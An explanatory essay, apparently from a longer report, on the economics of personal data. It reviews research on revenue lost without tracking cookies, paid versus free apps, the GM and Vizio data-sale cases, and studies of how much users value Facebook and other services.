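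Whether a company sells its users' data depends on the definition of "sell". The California Consumer Privacy Act defines it broadly, as making personal information available to a third party for money "or other valuable consideration".

A shop may be selling data even if it receives no money for it, for example when it lets an analytics company collect data about its visitors in return for a cheaper service. California's attorney general took this view of the cosmetics retailer Sephora, which had allowed other companies' trackers on its website. Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the case in 2022.

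Voters also added a special meaning of "share" to the act in 2020, which took effect in 2023. A business shares personal information if it passes the information to a third party for "cross-context behavioral advertising", even if it gets nothing in return. Such advertising is based on what people do on websites and apps other than the one they are using. Californians can tell a business to stop both selling and sharing their information. Passing data to a contractor that may use it only on the business's behalf generally doesn't count as selling or sharing.

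Suppose the shoe shop puts a social network's pixel on its website so that it can advertise to its visitors later. The shop is sharing the visitors' data and may be selling it. The network uses the data to choose advertisements on its own pages but doesn't pass it to anyone, so it neither sells nor shares the data in that transaction. A search engine that chooses advertisements based on a person's earlier searches there doesn't sell or share data either.

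A company can therefore keep a promise not to sell or share data while still recording it and using it itself, which was Zuboff's point about Google.

### What websites lose without cookies

Most of the evidence on the value of personal data comes from websites that lost access to third-party cookies. Apple began restricting these cookies in its Safari browser in 2017, and Google announced in early 2020 that Chrome would phase them out, according to *CriteoPrivateAds* (2025).

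Google had already tested the effect of disabling cookies, using a small random sample of users for 96 days (Ravichandran and Korula, 2019, *Effect of disabling third-party cookies on publisher revenue*). These users still saw advertisements, including contextual ones, but none based on their past browsing. Among the 500 publishers that earned most through Google's system, average revenue from these users fell by 52%, and the median publisher lost 64%. News sites lost 62% on average, while a handful of publishers lost less than 10%. Both researchers worked for Google, which had a large stake in the result, but the comparison itself is hard to fault because the users were chosen at random.

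Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020), in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, found the same figure using a different method. They studied Americans who had used the industry's AdChoices programme to opt out of behavioural advertising. Advertisements shown to these people earned 52% less than comparable advertisements shown to others. People chose for themselves whether to opt out, and those who did tended to be more skilled with technology, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the two groups rather than the effect of opting out. Only 0.23% of advertising views in the United States came from people who had opted out, and the industry lost about $8.58 in spending for each such person.

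Marotta and colleagues got a very different result. They examined a week of sales, covering millions of advertisements, at the websites of one large media company. After adjusting for other differences between visitors with and without cookies, such as device and location, they found that a cookie raised the company's revenue by only about 4%, or 8 cents per thousand advertisements.

Ravichandran and Korula objected that the study covered a single publisher and that its adjustments might have distorted the result. If cookies attract advertisers who buy larger, more expensive spaces, comparing only spaces of the same size removes some of the effect the study set out to measure. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the 4% figure depends on getting such choices right, whereas the result of a randomized experiment would not.

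The strongest evidence now comes from a much larger experiment in the first half of 2024. Google ran it in Chrome under the supervision of the CMA, and outside companies and researchers could take part. The experiment randomly assigned browsers to keep their cookies, lose them, or lose them and gain Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools that Google had designed as a replacement. One of these tools gave advertisers a person's general interests instead of a detailed browsing history.

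In *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?*, Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi (2025) analysed more than 200 million advertising views from this experiment, at over 5,000 publishers. They first estimated that revenue fell by 29.1% without cookies. The version published in the journal PNAS in 2026 reported a larger loss, about 35% worldwide and about 66% in the European Union, according to Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?*. Privacy Sandbox recovered only about 4% of the lost revenue, partly because few companies had adopted it and it made advertisements load more slowly. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation supported the research financially.

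Other tests from the same period point to losses of a similar size. Google (2024) measured falls of 20% and 18% for publishers on its two main systems with Privacy Sandbox switched on. The CMA put the typical fall in revenue per view at around 30%, also with Privacy Sandbox available, but said wider use of the tools might have improved the results.

In April 2025 Google said that Chrome would keep supporting third-party cookies after all. That October it announced the retirement of most of Privacy Sandbox. In *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026) tracked the Sandbox tools on the 10,000 most popular websites in the preceding months. Of the tools Google plans to keep, they found only one whose use was growing.

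### Why the estimates are so far apart

*Economic Consequences of Online Tracking Restrictions* (Miller and Skiera, 2023) reviews the research and reports estimated losses ranging from 6% to 65%. Some of this variation comes from which users are compared. A study by Beales and Eisenach, cited by Ravichandran and Korula, found that users without cookies earned publishers at least 37.5% less than users with new cookies and up to 66% less than users with old ones. The loss is larger relative to old cookies because they have a longer history attached.

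Besides revealing people's interests, a cookie lets an advertiser count how often somebody has seen an advertisement and check whether they later bought something. In the 2019 experiment, people without cookies closed advertisements 21% more often and were 29% more likely to complain of having seen the same one several times. The losses in these experiments therefore include the value of counting and checking, which a less intrusive system might provide without keeping a file on anyone's interests.

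Companies in the middle also take part of the money. According to the digital rights group EFF, staff at The Guardian bought advertisements in their own newspaper in 2016 and found that as little as 30% of what they spent reached it. Advertisers may therefore pay much more for a person they can track while the website gains little. This could explain why publishers might gain little from tracking even if advertisers gain a lot. It cannot explain the gap between Google's 52% and the 4% found by Marotta and colleagues, since both figures measure what publishers received.

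The main reason to be cautious about the large figures is that advertisers can move their money from one group of users to another. Suppose they have a fixed amount to spend on websites, and a researcher removes cookies from 1% of users. Advertisers now pay half as much to reach those users and spend the savings on the other 99%, which raises the price of reaching them by about half a per cent. The researcher correctly reports that users without cookies earn a website about half as much as users with them. But if everybody lost their cookies, advertisers would have no users with cookies to switch to, and because their budget is fixed, websites would earn as much as before.

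Real advertising budgets are not fixed. Ravichandran and Korula point out that advertisers who get poorer results might spend less or move to other kinds of advertising. Miller and Skiera cite an estimate that ending all online tracking would move between $32 billion and $39 billion from the open web to companies such as Meta, Google and Apple, which have plenty of their own data. The experiments reliably measure what a cookie is worth while other people still have theirs, but they are a poor guide to what a complete ban would cost.

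### What happened after Apple's restrictions

Apple has twice restricted tracking for all its customers at once, so researchers could test the effect by comparing them with other companies' customers, whom the restrictions didn't cover. In September 2020 it blocked third-party cookies in every browser on the iPhone. *Privacy Interventions and Publishers' Revenues* (Kircher, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) followed the prices of advertisements on American websites for a year afterwards, using a random sample of 100,000 advertising views for each month from a company that manages advertising for thousands of sites.

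The price of reaching iPhone users dropped below the price of reaching Android users and stayed lower until June 2021, after which the two were roughly equal. Over the whole period, the average website lost only 1.2% per view on iPhones, though larger sites lost more. The price of reaching people on desktop computers rose by 3.7% relative to the price of reaching Safari users on Macs, who had already been hard to track. Many iPhone owners also use a desktop computer, where advertisers could still track them, so advertisers seem to have paid extra to reach them there. That increase also faded by the summer of 2021.

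The recovery in ad prices doesn't show that websites can give up tracking without losing money. Kircher and colleagues think prices recovered because the industry found other ways to identify people. If so, iPhone users gained less privacy than Apple's policy suggested. The sample also covers only the price of each ad view, not websites' total revenue.

In April 2021 Apple went further and required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. *Economic Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework (ATT)* (Kraft, Skiera and Koschella, 2023) studied app publishers' advertising revenue after this change. Kircher and colleagues report its estimate as a 20% fall in revenue per view.

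Few apps seem to have started charging as a result. PPC Land, a trade publication, describes a four-year study in which 1,535 of the iPhone apps in the sample started charging for downloads and 1,340 stopped. According to Kircher and colleagues, *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2023) could not show that the prompt affected app development.

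Restrictions have done more lasting harm where advertisers had no alternative. A study by Kircher and Jens Foerderer found that creators made considerably fewer children's videos after YouTube stopped targeted advertising on them. The rule applied on every device, and creators had few other ways to earn money from these videos. By contrast, Kircher and colleagues cite research that found no decline in the amount or quality of website content after Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018. But many websites did not comply with that law, so the finding is weak evidence of what happens when tracking stops.

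### What outside data is worth to advertisers

Website revenue is only part of the value of data, since advertisers pay for it only if they expect to gain too. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on the gains to advertisers, covering more than 70,000 of them on Facebook and Instagram. All of them were using pixels to find likely buyers. For a small share of each campaign, Meta ignored the purchases that the pixels reported and showed the advertisement to people who seemed likely to click.

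Someone who sees an advertisement for shoes and then buys a pair might have bought them anyway. The researchers therefore withheld each advertisement from a random group and counted only the extra customers among people who could see it. The median cost of an extra customer was $38.16 with the outside data. Without it, assuming the median loss in effectiveness, the cost rose 31% to $49.93. At those prices, $1,000 brings in about 26 extra customers with the data and 20 without.

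So the data matters, though most of the advertising still works without it. Small advertisers lost more without it. The researchers also followed people for six months and found that the outside data brought in more lasting customers per dollar, which counts against the idea that it merely helped advertisers push people into purchases they regretted.

The experiment removed only some of the data Meta had about people. According to the team's 2023 presentation, Meta changed only what it was trying to predict, from purchases to clicks, and kept using everything else it knew about them. Wernerfelt and colleagues also caution that ad prices might change if every advertiser lost the outside data, and that they did not measure how much users value privacy.

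Apple's permission prompt stopped Meta from getting much of the same data from iPhones. In *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, Aridor, Che and colleagues (2025) studied the effect on online shops, using data on more than 4,200 firms. An earlier version of the paper reported that click rates fell by 37% on the Meta advertisements that depended most on outside data. Shops moved some of their spending to Google, but those that had relied heavily on Meta still lost between 8% and 40% of their revenue relative to those that had not. Smaller shops suffered most of the loss.

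That wide range shows how much the answer depends on the method. The comparison is also between shops, so some of the lost sales may have gone to other shops. For example, a customer who would have found a small shoe shop through Instagram may have bought shoes from a large one instead. The small shop still lost the sale, and such losses are the best argument that tracking has benefits beyond the advertising industry.

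Google's own services appear to need outside data less than independent websites do. When Google tested replacing cookies with one of its Privacy Sandbox tools for measuring purchases, the CMA reported that its search engine lost up to 10% of revenue and YouTube lost between 10% and 20%. Google still had its own records of users in that test, as Meta did in the Wernerfelt experiment, so neither result shows what those records are worth. Search probably lost less because someone who searches for a waterproof tent has already typed in what they want to buy, whereas someone watching a music video has told advertisers much less about what they want.

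## Does free mean data is the product, and does paying prevent it?

Companies can earn money from data about their users, though estimates of how much differ widely. The saying "if you are not paying, you are the product" seems to offer a quick way to tell which companies do this by looking at the price. People use it to claim both that free services make money from their users' data and that paid services do not.

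### What follows from the saying

The saying "if it's free, you are the product" does not imply that paying stops a company from profiting from your data. A company may charge its customers and make money from their data as well. A reader called marcH (2025) used this point to defend the saying in *If it's free, you really are the product*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN.net. On this view, critics who object that paying gives no protection are disputing a claim the saying does not make.

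People often infer more from an "if" sentence than it logically implies. When a parent tells a child "if you tidy your room, you can watch television", the child understands that an untidy room means no television. Linguists call this an invited inference. The saying that users of a free service are the product similarly encourages people to trust paid products, and Apple benefited from that inference when Tim Cook used the saying.

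Wikipedia is a counterexample to the claim that a free service makes your data the product. Most readers pay nothing, yet it makes no money from their data because donors fund it.

In this section, a service makes money from data if it sells the data or uses it to sell something, such as advertising, to anyone other than the user. A film service that records what its subscribers watch only to suggest other films does not count. Zuboff calls this use of data the reinvestment cycle. Under this definition, some free services make money from data and others do not, and the same is true of paid services.

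| | Makes money from users' data | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Facebook, which uses data to sell advertising | Wikipedia, which runs mostly on donations |
| Paid | General Motors cars with the Smart Driver feature, which GM ended in 2024 | Mullvad, a private-browsing service that doesn't ask customers for a name or email address |

Mullvad says it holds no customer records. According to the company, Swedish police came to its office with a search warrant in April 2023 and left without any customer data.

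Both claims have counterexamples, so neither holds as a strict rule. They might still be useful rules of thumb if most free services use people's data and most paid ones don't, but checking that would require counting how many of each do.

### Free and paid versions of the same app

Han, Reyes and colleagues (2020), in *The Price is (Not) Right*, compared 5,877 free Android apps with their paid versions, which they bought in April 2019 for an average of $2.35 each. Both versions came from the same developer, so the study avoids comparing unrelated apps, such as a free game and a paid accounting program, that differ in much more than price.

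The researchers ran each pair at the same time on two identical phones, while a program made the same random taps and swipes on both. They recorded what the apps sent over the internet and searched it for sensitive data, such as locations, phone numbers, email addresses and codes that let companies recognize a particular phone.

Only 1,599 of the free apps, or 27%, sent any such data to a remote server. The true share is probably higher, because earlier research found that random tapping reaches only about 61% of the screens a human user would see. These free apps are also unusual because each had a paid version. A developer may give away a simple version mainly to sell the better one, which reduces the need to make money from data.

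The researchers then compared those 1,599 apps with their paid versions. In 32% of the pairs, the paid version sent all the same data to the same places. In another 16% it sent some of it, and in the remaining 52% it sent none. Han and colleagues correctly emphasize that paying does not guarantee privacy, but in about half the pairs it stopped the sharing they had observed, so whether an app is paid is some evidence of how much data it shares.

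Advertising companies mostly disappeared from the paid versions. Of 199 free apps that contacted the advertising company Criteo, only 4 had paid versions that did. Companies that supply other tools tended to stay. Of 406 free apps that contacted Crashlytics, a Google-owned service that reports crashes to developers, 346 had paid versions that contacted it too. Unity, which supplies software for building games and also runs an advertising business, remained in 252 of 341 pairs. When developers make an ad-free version, they seem to remove the advertising and leave most of the other code alone.

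The 32% figure is good evidence that many developers change little for paying customers, but weaker evidence that they make money from those customers' data. For example, an app that reports a crash to Google sends data to another company, but the developer does not necessarily earn anything from it. The researchers say further work would have to establish why the apps sent the data.

The study also reports two higher figures. When a free app had access to sensitive parts of the phone, such as its location or contacts, 74% of the paid versions had all the same access. And 45% of paid versions contained all the outside code in their free versions. The same caution applies to both figures, because they describe what an app can do, and some of the code may never run.

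One zombie game with more than a million installs listed "no advertisement" among the benefits of its paid version, yet that version sent all the same tracking data as the free one, including to the advertising companies Chartboost and AdColony. Buyers could rarely have found out about such tracking in advance. Among the 2,499 pairs of free and paid apps whose privacy policies the researchers could compare, only 92 had policies that described any difference between the versions.

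*Can You Pay for Privacy?* (2020), a companion article, uses the same 5,877 pairs, so the two papers are not independent tests. Its lead author was Kenneth Bamberger, a law professor on the team.

The team also asked 998 Americans to imagine a 99-cent, ad-free version of a popular free app such as Instagram. When asked directly, people expected the paid version to be better on privacy, and especially to share less with advertisers. But when asked an open question about whether the two versions would treat personal data differently, only 28.7% thought so. In *Do You Get What You Pay For?*, Han, Reyes and colleagues (2019) presented an earlier survey to US regulators. When asked how a free and a paid app might differ, just 1% of people in that survey mentioned privacy or security, while almost half mentioned advertisements. So people tend to believe that paying protects their data, but few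 seem to think about it until someone raises the subject.

### Cars, televisions and internet connections

Spending thousands of dollars on a product, rather than $2 on an app, may not protect a customer's data. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused General Motors and its connected-car service OnStar of collecting precise locations and driving records from millions of vehicles and selling them without drivers' informed consent.

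The data came from an OnStar feature called Smart Driver, which recorded details such as how often a driver sped or braked hard. According to Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026), data brokers such as LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk could sell this information to insurers, who could use it to charge some drivers more. GM closed Smart Driver less than two months after *The New York Times* exposed the sales in 2024.

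The word "product" fits this case better than it fits Facebook or Google, which keep the data they collect and sell advertisers access to people. GM sold the data itself. Its customers had already paid for their cars, and some may then have paid more for insurance because of what the cars recorded.

The FTC finalized its order against GM in January 2026. For five years, GM may not give drivers' location or behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies, which supply such records to insurers and lenders. For 20 years, it must get express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from people's cars, with a few exceptions such as sending a location to emergency services. It must also let customers see their data and ask for its deletion.

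GM has since agreed to pay $220 million to 36 states (Walford, 2026, *GM Agrees to $232.75 Million in Settlements Over Selling Connected Car Data*). It had settled with California for $12.75 million earlier in the year. "People bought a car, not a tracking device," Oregon's attorney general said (Constantin, 2026, *GM to pay $220m to settle claims it sold Smart Driver data*). The states accused GM of selling the data of nearly 10.3 million drivers (Law360, *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*), so the $220 million comes to about $21 per driver.

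In 2017 the television maker Vizio paid $2.2 million to settle charges by the FTC and the state of New Jersey that it had recorded, second by second, what people watched on 11 million televisions and had sold the records. The payment came to 20 cents per television. The settlement required Vizio to delete older records and ask for consent, but it let the company keep recording and selling the viewing data of people who agreed. Walmart bought Vizio in December 2024, partly for its advertising business.

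In 2021, FTC staff examined six large American internet providers, whose customers usually pay a monthly fee. Several combined what people did online with data from their other businesses, and some grouped customers by race or sexual orientation for advertising. Some promised not to sell personal data but let other companies use it in other ways. The FTC's report was a study rather than a legal case, so it did not require the providers to change anything. In 2017, Congress had repealed federal rules that would have required providers to ask permission before using people's browsing histories.

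These examples don't show how common such practices are among paid products, because journalists and regulators choose cases where something seems wrong. But they do show that a high price does not guarantee protection. There is no economic reason why it should, since a firm can do best by both charging its customers and earning advertising revenue from them, as in the pricing example at the start. Some buyers of Vizio televisions may even have paid less because of the tracking, without knowing why.

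### Do users have power without paying?

Several writers who have run websites have argued that the saying is wrong about free services too. In *I'm Not The Product, But I Play One On The Internet* (December 2012), Derek Powazek argued against the idea that a person must be either a customer or a product. He had run *JPG Magazine*, which sold copies and advertisements and paid members whose photographs it printed, so the same person might be a reader, an audience for advertisers and a paid contributor. Offline businesses also combine these roles. Shops with loyalty cards, for instance, charge customers but give them a discount for letting the shop monitor what they buy.

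Powazek also disliked that people used the saying to dismiss complaints, as though someone who pays nothing has no right to object. In his experience, there was "no correlation" between how much users paid and how well companies treated them. The free blogging service Tumblr had recently given him quick, helpful support, while his internet provider, which he paid more than $50 a month, had given him poor support.

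This is one man's experience, and it is mostly about customer service. Tumblr was also a young company funded largely by investors, so it could be generous while it was trying to grow. A company can answer emails promptly and still sell data, so good support doesn't show whether it protects users' privacy.

Mike Masnick took up Powazek's argument in Techdirt's *Stop Saying 'If You're Not Paying, You're The Product'*, a post from the same month. He reasoned that every company wants to please its users, because it can't survive without them, and also wants to make money. Those aims sometimes conflict, whether or not the users pay. Several readers replied that Masnick had missed the point, because the saying was about where the money comes from, not about how well a company would treat anyone.

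The writer and computer scientist Ramez Naam gave the fullest version of the argument in *Actually* (2014). He argued that users, unlike products, can leave a service, try a rival, use it less or complain in public. Naam had spent seven years working on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, where staff called users customers and worried constantly about whether they would come back. He thought Facebook had introduced clearer privacy controls over the previous six months in response to this kind of pressure.

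This argument is right that users aren't passive goods, but they can only react to what they notice. People can tell within days if a search engine's results get worse, but a driver had no way of noticing that a broker had received a record of last week's braking. The Facebook controls that Naam praised let people choose who could see their information, but someone can hide a post from every colleague without hiding it from Facebook.

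The Smart Driver case partly supports Naam, since GM ended the programme soon after the public learned about it. But it also shows how weak the pressure on GM was until then. GM had regulators to fear as well as customers, so it's hard to say which of them led it to end the programme.

### The lock-in argument

Even users who do notice may find it too hard to leave. Doctorow makes this the centre of his case against the saying in his April 2024 post *Paying for it doesn't make it a market*. He argues that a company's treatment of people depends much more on how much they would lose by leaving than on whether they pay.

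Doctorow supports this by comparing the groups that deal with technology companies. The saying implies that advertisers should be treated well because they pay, but he says platforms overcharge them and mislead them about how many people see their advertisements. Skilled engineers are not customers, yet companies gave them free gourmet meals and share options while engineers were scarce. Cleaners at the same companies were easy to replace and got much less. Users of a social network stay because their friends are there, and even when everyone in a group wants to leave, they struggle to agree on when to go and where.

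Suppose one service is worth $10 a month to somebody and a free rival is worth $7. If the better service is also free, the company can make it up to $3 a month worse, by adding ads or tracking, before the person would rather switch. If it charges $2 a month, it can make the service only $1 worse. Now suppose the person is locked in because all their friends use the service and would not move to the rival, which makes it worth another $20 a month. The company can then make the service up to $23 a month worse if it is free, or $21 worse if it charges $2.

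| | Friends don't matter | Friends add $20 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $3 | $23 |
| $2 a month | $1 | $21 |

The figures show how much worse the company can make the service without losing this user. Charging $2 lowers this limit slightly, because a paying user has less to lose by leaving, but the user's friends matter ten times as much. The example assumes that people notice when a service gets worse. If they don't, as in the GM case, no limit applies.

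Doctorow's main example of a paid product is again Apple. In a conference talk reported in *Cory Doctorow on how we lost the internet* (Edge, 2025), he says that 96% of iPhone users refused tracking by companies such as Facebook when Apple gave them the choice. He accuses Apple of then secretly collecting the same kind of information for its own advertising business, without letting users refuse. Someone who has spent $1,000 on an iPhone and bought apps for it can't easily switch to another phone. Apple's locks on the phone also make it hard to install software that blocks Apple's own tracking, whereas anyone can add an ad blocker to a web browser.

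The talk, as Edge reports it, also covers people the company pays. Hospitals in the United States increasingly hire nurses through apps, and Doctorow says these apps buy nurses' financial records from data brokers and offer lower pay to those with heavy credit card debt. If so, the apps use a nurse's data against her even though she is neither a paying customer nor a user of a free service.

The lock-in argument explains more of these cases than the saying does, but Doctorow supports it with examples rather than measurements. It also explains only a company's opportunity to misuse data. The company needs a reason as well, and its source of income often supplies one. Wikipedia would be hard for its readers to replace, yet it carries no advertising. Han and colleagues compared paid apps with free versions that shared data, and half of the paid apps did not send that data, even though nothing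 suggests their users could leave more easily. Doctorow (2022) allows for this in *Even if you're paying for the product, you're still the product*, where he sums up his view as "Incentives matter, but impunity matters more".

### Who else is paying?

The saying is easiest to defend as advice to find out who pays for a service and why. Powazek accepts this much, since he thinks people should consider the business models of companies they trust with their data. The software developer Ben Kuhn goes further and thinks that whoever pays for a service shapes what its makers try to achieve, although he finds most worry about data collection exaggerated.

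Facebook earns more when people spend more time looking at it. Up to a point it can increase that time by making them happier, but after that, Kuhn argues, it has to use tricks, such as putting dull posts between the interesting ones so that people keep scrolling in the hope of a reward, or sending notifications about parties 3,000 miles away. A company that charges a flat monthly fee also wants people to keep subscribing, but it gains nothing directly from an extra hour of scrolling once they have decided to renew.

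Kuhn estimates the possible scale of the harm by supposing that all time on Facebook is wasted. Two billion people spending 50 minutes a day would lose 100 billion minutes. By comparison, the world smokes 16 billion cigarettes a day, and if each one shortens a life by 11 minutes, smokers lose 176 billion minutes. He admits the comparison is exaggerated, because some of the time on Facebook is worth having. His argument also depends partly on lock-in, because he says unhappy users would go elsewhere in a well-functioning market.

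It is more useful to ask who pays for a product than what it costs its users. OSNews, a technology site, lists the web browser Firefox among free products whose users are not the product. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, has long received most of its income from Google, which pays to be the browser's default search engine. Someone who cares about privacy would want to know that Google is paying to reach Firefox's users, even though this doesn't mean Mozilla sells their data.

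People are most likely to forget to ask who pays for a product when they are buying it themselves, because the answer seems obvious. A GM buyer would have said "I do" and looked no further. A better question is who else pays the company, and what they get for it. Even then, GM's customers would have needed the company to tell them about the data brokers. Asking this also won't identify companies that want data for their own use, as some makers of AI assistants do, even from paying subscribers.

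## Is personal data a fair price for a free service?

People who defend advertising-funded services often concede that the companies profit from personal data, but argue that users still get the better deal. A person gives up a record of searches and clicks that is of little use to them, and gets a search engine, maps and a way to keep up with friends. Economists have estimated what such services are worth to their users, but have found it much harder to put a price on what users lose.

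### What people want for giving up Facebook

The usual measure of a buyer's gain is consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what they actually pay. Someone who would pay $100 for shoes that cost $70 gains $30. A free service has no price or sales records from which to estimate this gain, so in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers asked people to choose between keeping a service and giving it up for money.

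In the summers of 2016 and 2017, researchers recruited representative samples of American Facebook users through a market research firm. They offered each person a single amount, between $1 and $1,000, to stay off Facebook for a month. They promised to carry out the choice of one in every 200 respondents, and to pay those who had accepted after checking that they had stayed off. This gave people a reason to answer honestly, since someone who needed at least $40 to leave would be worse off refusing $60 or accepting $20.

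The median user wanted $48.49 to leave the service in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017, but the margins of error are wide enough that the value may not have fallen.

The same team ran a similar experiment with students in a European laboratory. The median student wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month, €97 for Facebook and €59 for maps on a phone. The median was less than €7 for Instagram and zero for Twitter.

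They also made hypothetical offers to a much larger sample of American internet users. The median respondent wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, $8,414 to go without email and $322 to go without social media.

These yearly amounts are rough at best. The 2017 experiment implies that people would want about $450 to give up Facebook for a year, which is more than they wanted for giving up all social media. The larger sample included people who hardly use social media, so some gap makes sense. But Americans also wanted only $155 to give up every messaging service for a year, less than a third of what the European students wanted for a month without WhatsApp. The ranking is easier to believe than the amounts. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a later experiment on ten digital services, in which Google Search again came first.

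People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that this gap can be very large for free digital goods, so the $48 isn't an estimate of what Facebook could charge.

The amount of money people would need to give up Facebook only partly accounts for privacy. Someone who hates being tracked would need less, so the amount measures what Facebook is worth to them minus whatever bothers them about it. But people can subtract only the problems that they know about and that leaving would undo, and taking a month off doesn't erase the data Facebook has already collected.

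The experiment also offered only a choice between Facebook as it is and no Facebook at all. Suppose a user values Facebook at $48 a month with tracking and would value it at $55 without. The experiment records the $48 gain but not the $7 lost to tracking. Measuring that loss would require comparing Facebook with and without tracking.

### Nine years without advertisements

In 2013 Facebook began assigning 0.5% of its users at random to a group that sees no advertisements in the newsfeed, the main list of posts. People stay in that group for as long as they use Facebook, so they have never seen an advertisement in the newsfeed. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) compared how much this group and other users valued Facebook.

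In March and April 2022, selected adults in thirteen countries, including the United States, Mexico, Japan and most of the larger countries of western Europe, saw a survey invitation at the top of their newsfeed. The researchers offered each person between $5 and $100 to deactivate their account for a month, and told them that some who accepted would get the money. They received 53,083 usable answers.

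Users without advertisements wanted a median of $31.95, and users with them wanted $31.04. The difference of about 90 cents could easily be due to chance. Among Americans in the sample, the median was $49, close to the 2016 result.

This is the best evidence the defenders have. Facebook earned about $16 a month from each user in the United States and Canada in early 2022, according to Meta accounts cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The median American user wanted three times that amount to give up Facebook, and the advertisements seem to have made the service only slightly less valuable to users.

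Four of the seven researchers worked for Meta, and a fifth had worked there during the research. Random assignment makes the result hard to dismiss over these ties, but nobody outside the company could repeat the experiment.

The estimate is also less precise than it looks. It is consistent with advertisements making Facebook worth up to $3.06 a month less to the median user, or up to $1.25 more. A loss of $3.06 is small next to $31, but it is close to Facebook's average worldwide revenue of $3.18 a month per user. Facebook earned more than that from the users in the experiment, because most of the thirteen countries are richer than the world average. Even so, the experiment cannot rule out that advertisements reduce Facebook's value to users by a fair part of the revenue the advertisements bring in.

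People who saw advertisements also spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. The researchers could not tell whether these users enjoyed it less or had clicked on an advertisement and left to buy something.

Some of the stated amounts are probably too low. The researchers emailed real offers to 381 people who had accepted in the survey. Only 170 accepted the real offer, and 113 stayed off Facebook for the month. Some people will have missed the email, but others may have found they wanted Facebook more than they had thought.

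The experiment's greatest limitation is that it removed advertisements but not data collection. Both groups used a service that records what they do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that they did not vary the kind or amount of data used to choose the advertisements, and they leave that question to future work. Their result therefore bears on the attention advertisements take and the annoyance they cause. Someone who doesn't mind seeing advertisements may still mind Facebook collecting the data used to choose them, and would mind it just as much in the ad-free group.

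### Resigned or willing?

Marketers often argue that people know companies collect their data and keep using the services anyway, so they must think the exchange worthwhile. Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper tested this claim in *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015) through telephone interviews with 1,506 American internet users.

Most people rejected the exchange of data for benefits when the interviewer described it as a trade. 71% disagreed that it is fair for a shop to monitor what they do online in return for free Wi-Fi, and 55% disagreed that a shop may use what it knows about them to build a picture of them, even to improve its service. 91% disagreed that it is fair for a company to collect information about them without their knowing in return for a discount, though the words "without my knowing" make that statement easy to reject. Only 4% agreed with all three statements. By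 a looser measure, which averaged each person's answers, 21% supported such exchanges.

The interviewers then gave a concrete example, in which the supermarket a person went to most would give them discounts in exchange for a record of everything they bought. This time, 43% said yes. Fewer accepted when the interviewers described what the supermarket might infer from the record: 33% if it would infer whether they bought low-fat food, 21% for the health of someone in their family, and 19% for their race or ethnic background.

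Turow and colleagues argue that people accept data exchanges they don't approve of because they are resigned. They count people as resigned if they want control over what marketers can learn about them online but have come to accept that they have little. In their sample, 58% were resigned. Among those who took the supermarket's offer, 57% were resigned and only 32% supported such exchanges in principle.

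That comparison is weak evidence. Of the people who accepted the discount, 57% were resigned, but so were 58% of everyone surveyed. Working back from the percentages, about 42% of resigned people accepted the discount, compared with about 44% of the others. Among supporters of such exchanges, about 65% accepted, compared with 37% of everyone else. The researchers report no statistical relationship between resignation and accepting the discount, but a fairly strong one between support and accepting it. So the survey doesn't show that people hand over data because they are resigned.

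It does show that accepting an offer is poor evidence that someone approves of it. About two-thirds of the people who took the discount did not support such exchanges even by the looser measure, and 40% of them rejected the idea of a shop using their data to build a picture of them. Many also misunderstood the terms. About 65% did not know that a website with a privacy policy may still share their information without permission, and about half wrongly believed that a supermarket needs permission to sell records of their food purchases.

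However, those who knew most about marketers' practices were more likely to be resigned, so clearer notices might not produce satisfied customers or real agreement.

The survey is more than ten years old, and only one in ten of the people interviewers tried to reach took part. It is also more about shops than free online services, and a discount is easier to refuse than a service that one's friends use to make plans.

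### When everybody else is on the app

That last difference also affects the dollar figures. When a Facebook user demands $48 to leave for a month, everyone else stays. Part of the $48 may reflect the pleasure of using Facebook, and part may be compensation for being the one person left out. If Facebook did not exist, nobody would be left out in this way.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, separated the two in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. They then asked how much the student would need if the other participants at their university had also been offered money to leave. Finally, they asked how much the student would pay, or want to be paid, to have all the participants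 deactivate, including themselves. The researchers told students they would carry out this last plan if they could recruit two-thirds of the university's students.

| Average value to current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else stays on | $55 | $47 |
| Others have been offered money to leave | $39 | $37 |
| All participants leave together | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative figures mean that the average user would have paid to lose the app if other users lost it too. Bursztyn and colleagues report that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have done so. They call this a product market trap.

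The first and last rows give the size of the trap. The average TikTok user is $24 worse off on a campus where everyone uses TikTok than on one where nobody does, but $55 better off using it than staying away while everyone else uses it. Staying away alone is therefore $79 worse than being on a campus without TikTok ($24 + $55). The $55 on its own would wrongly suggest that TikTok makes these students better off.

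The researchers ran the same experiment on map apps and found large positive values throughout, so a general dislike of phones or technology companies does not explain the result. Asking people directly gave more mixed results. The researchers' policy paper, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports that 57% of Instagram users but only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app. For maps, the figure was 5% of respondents.

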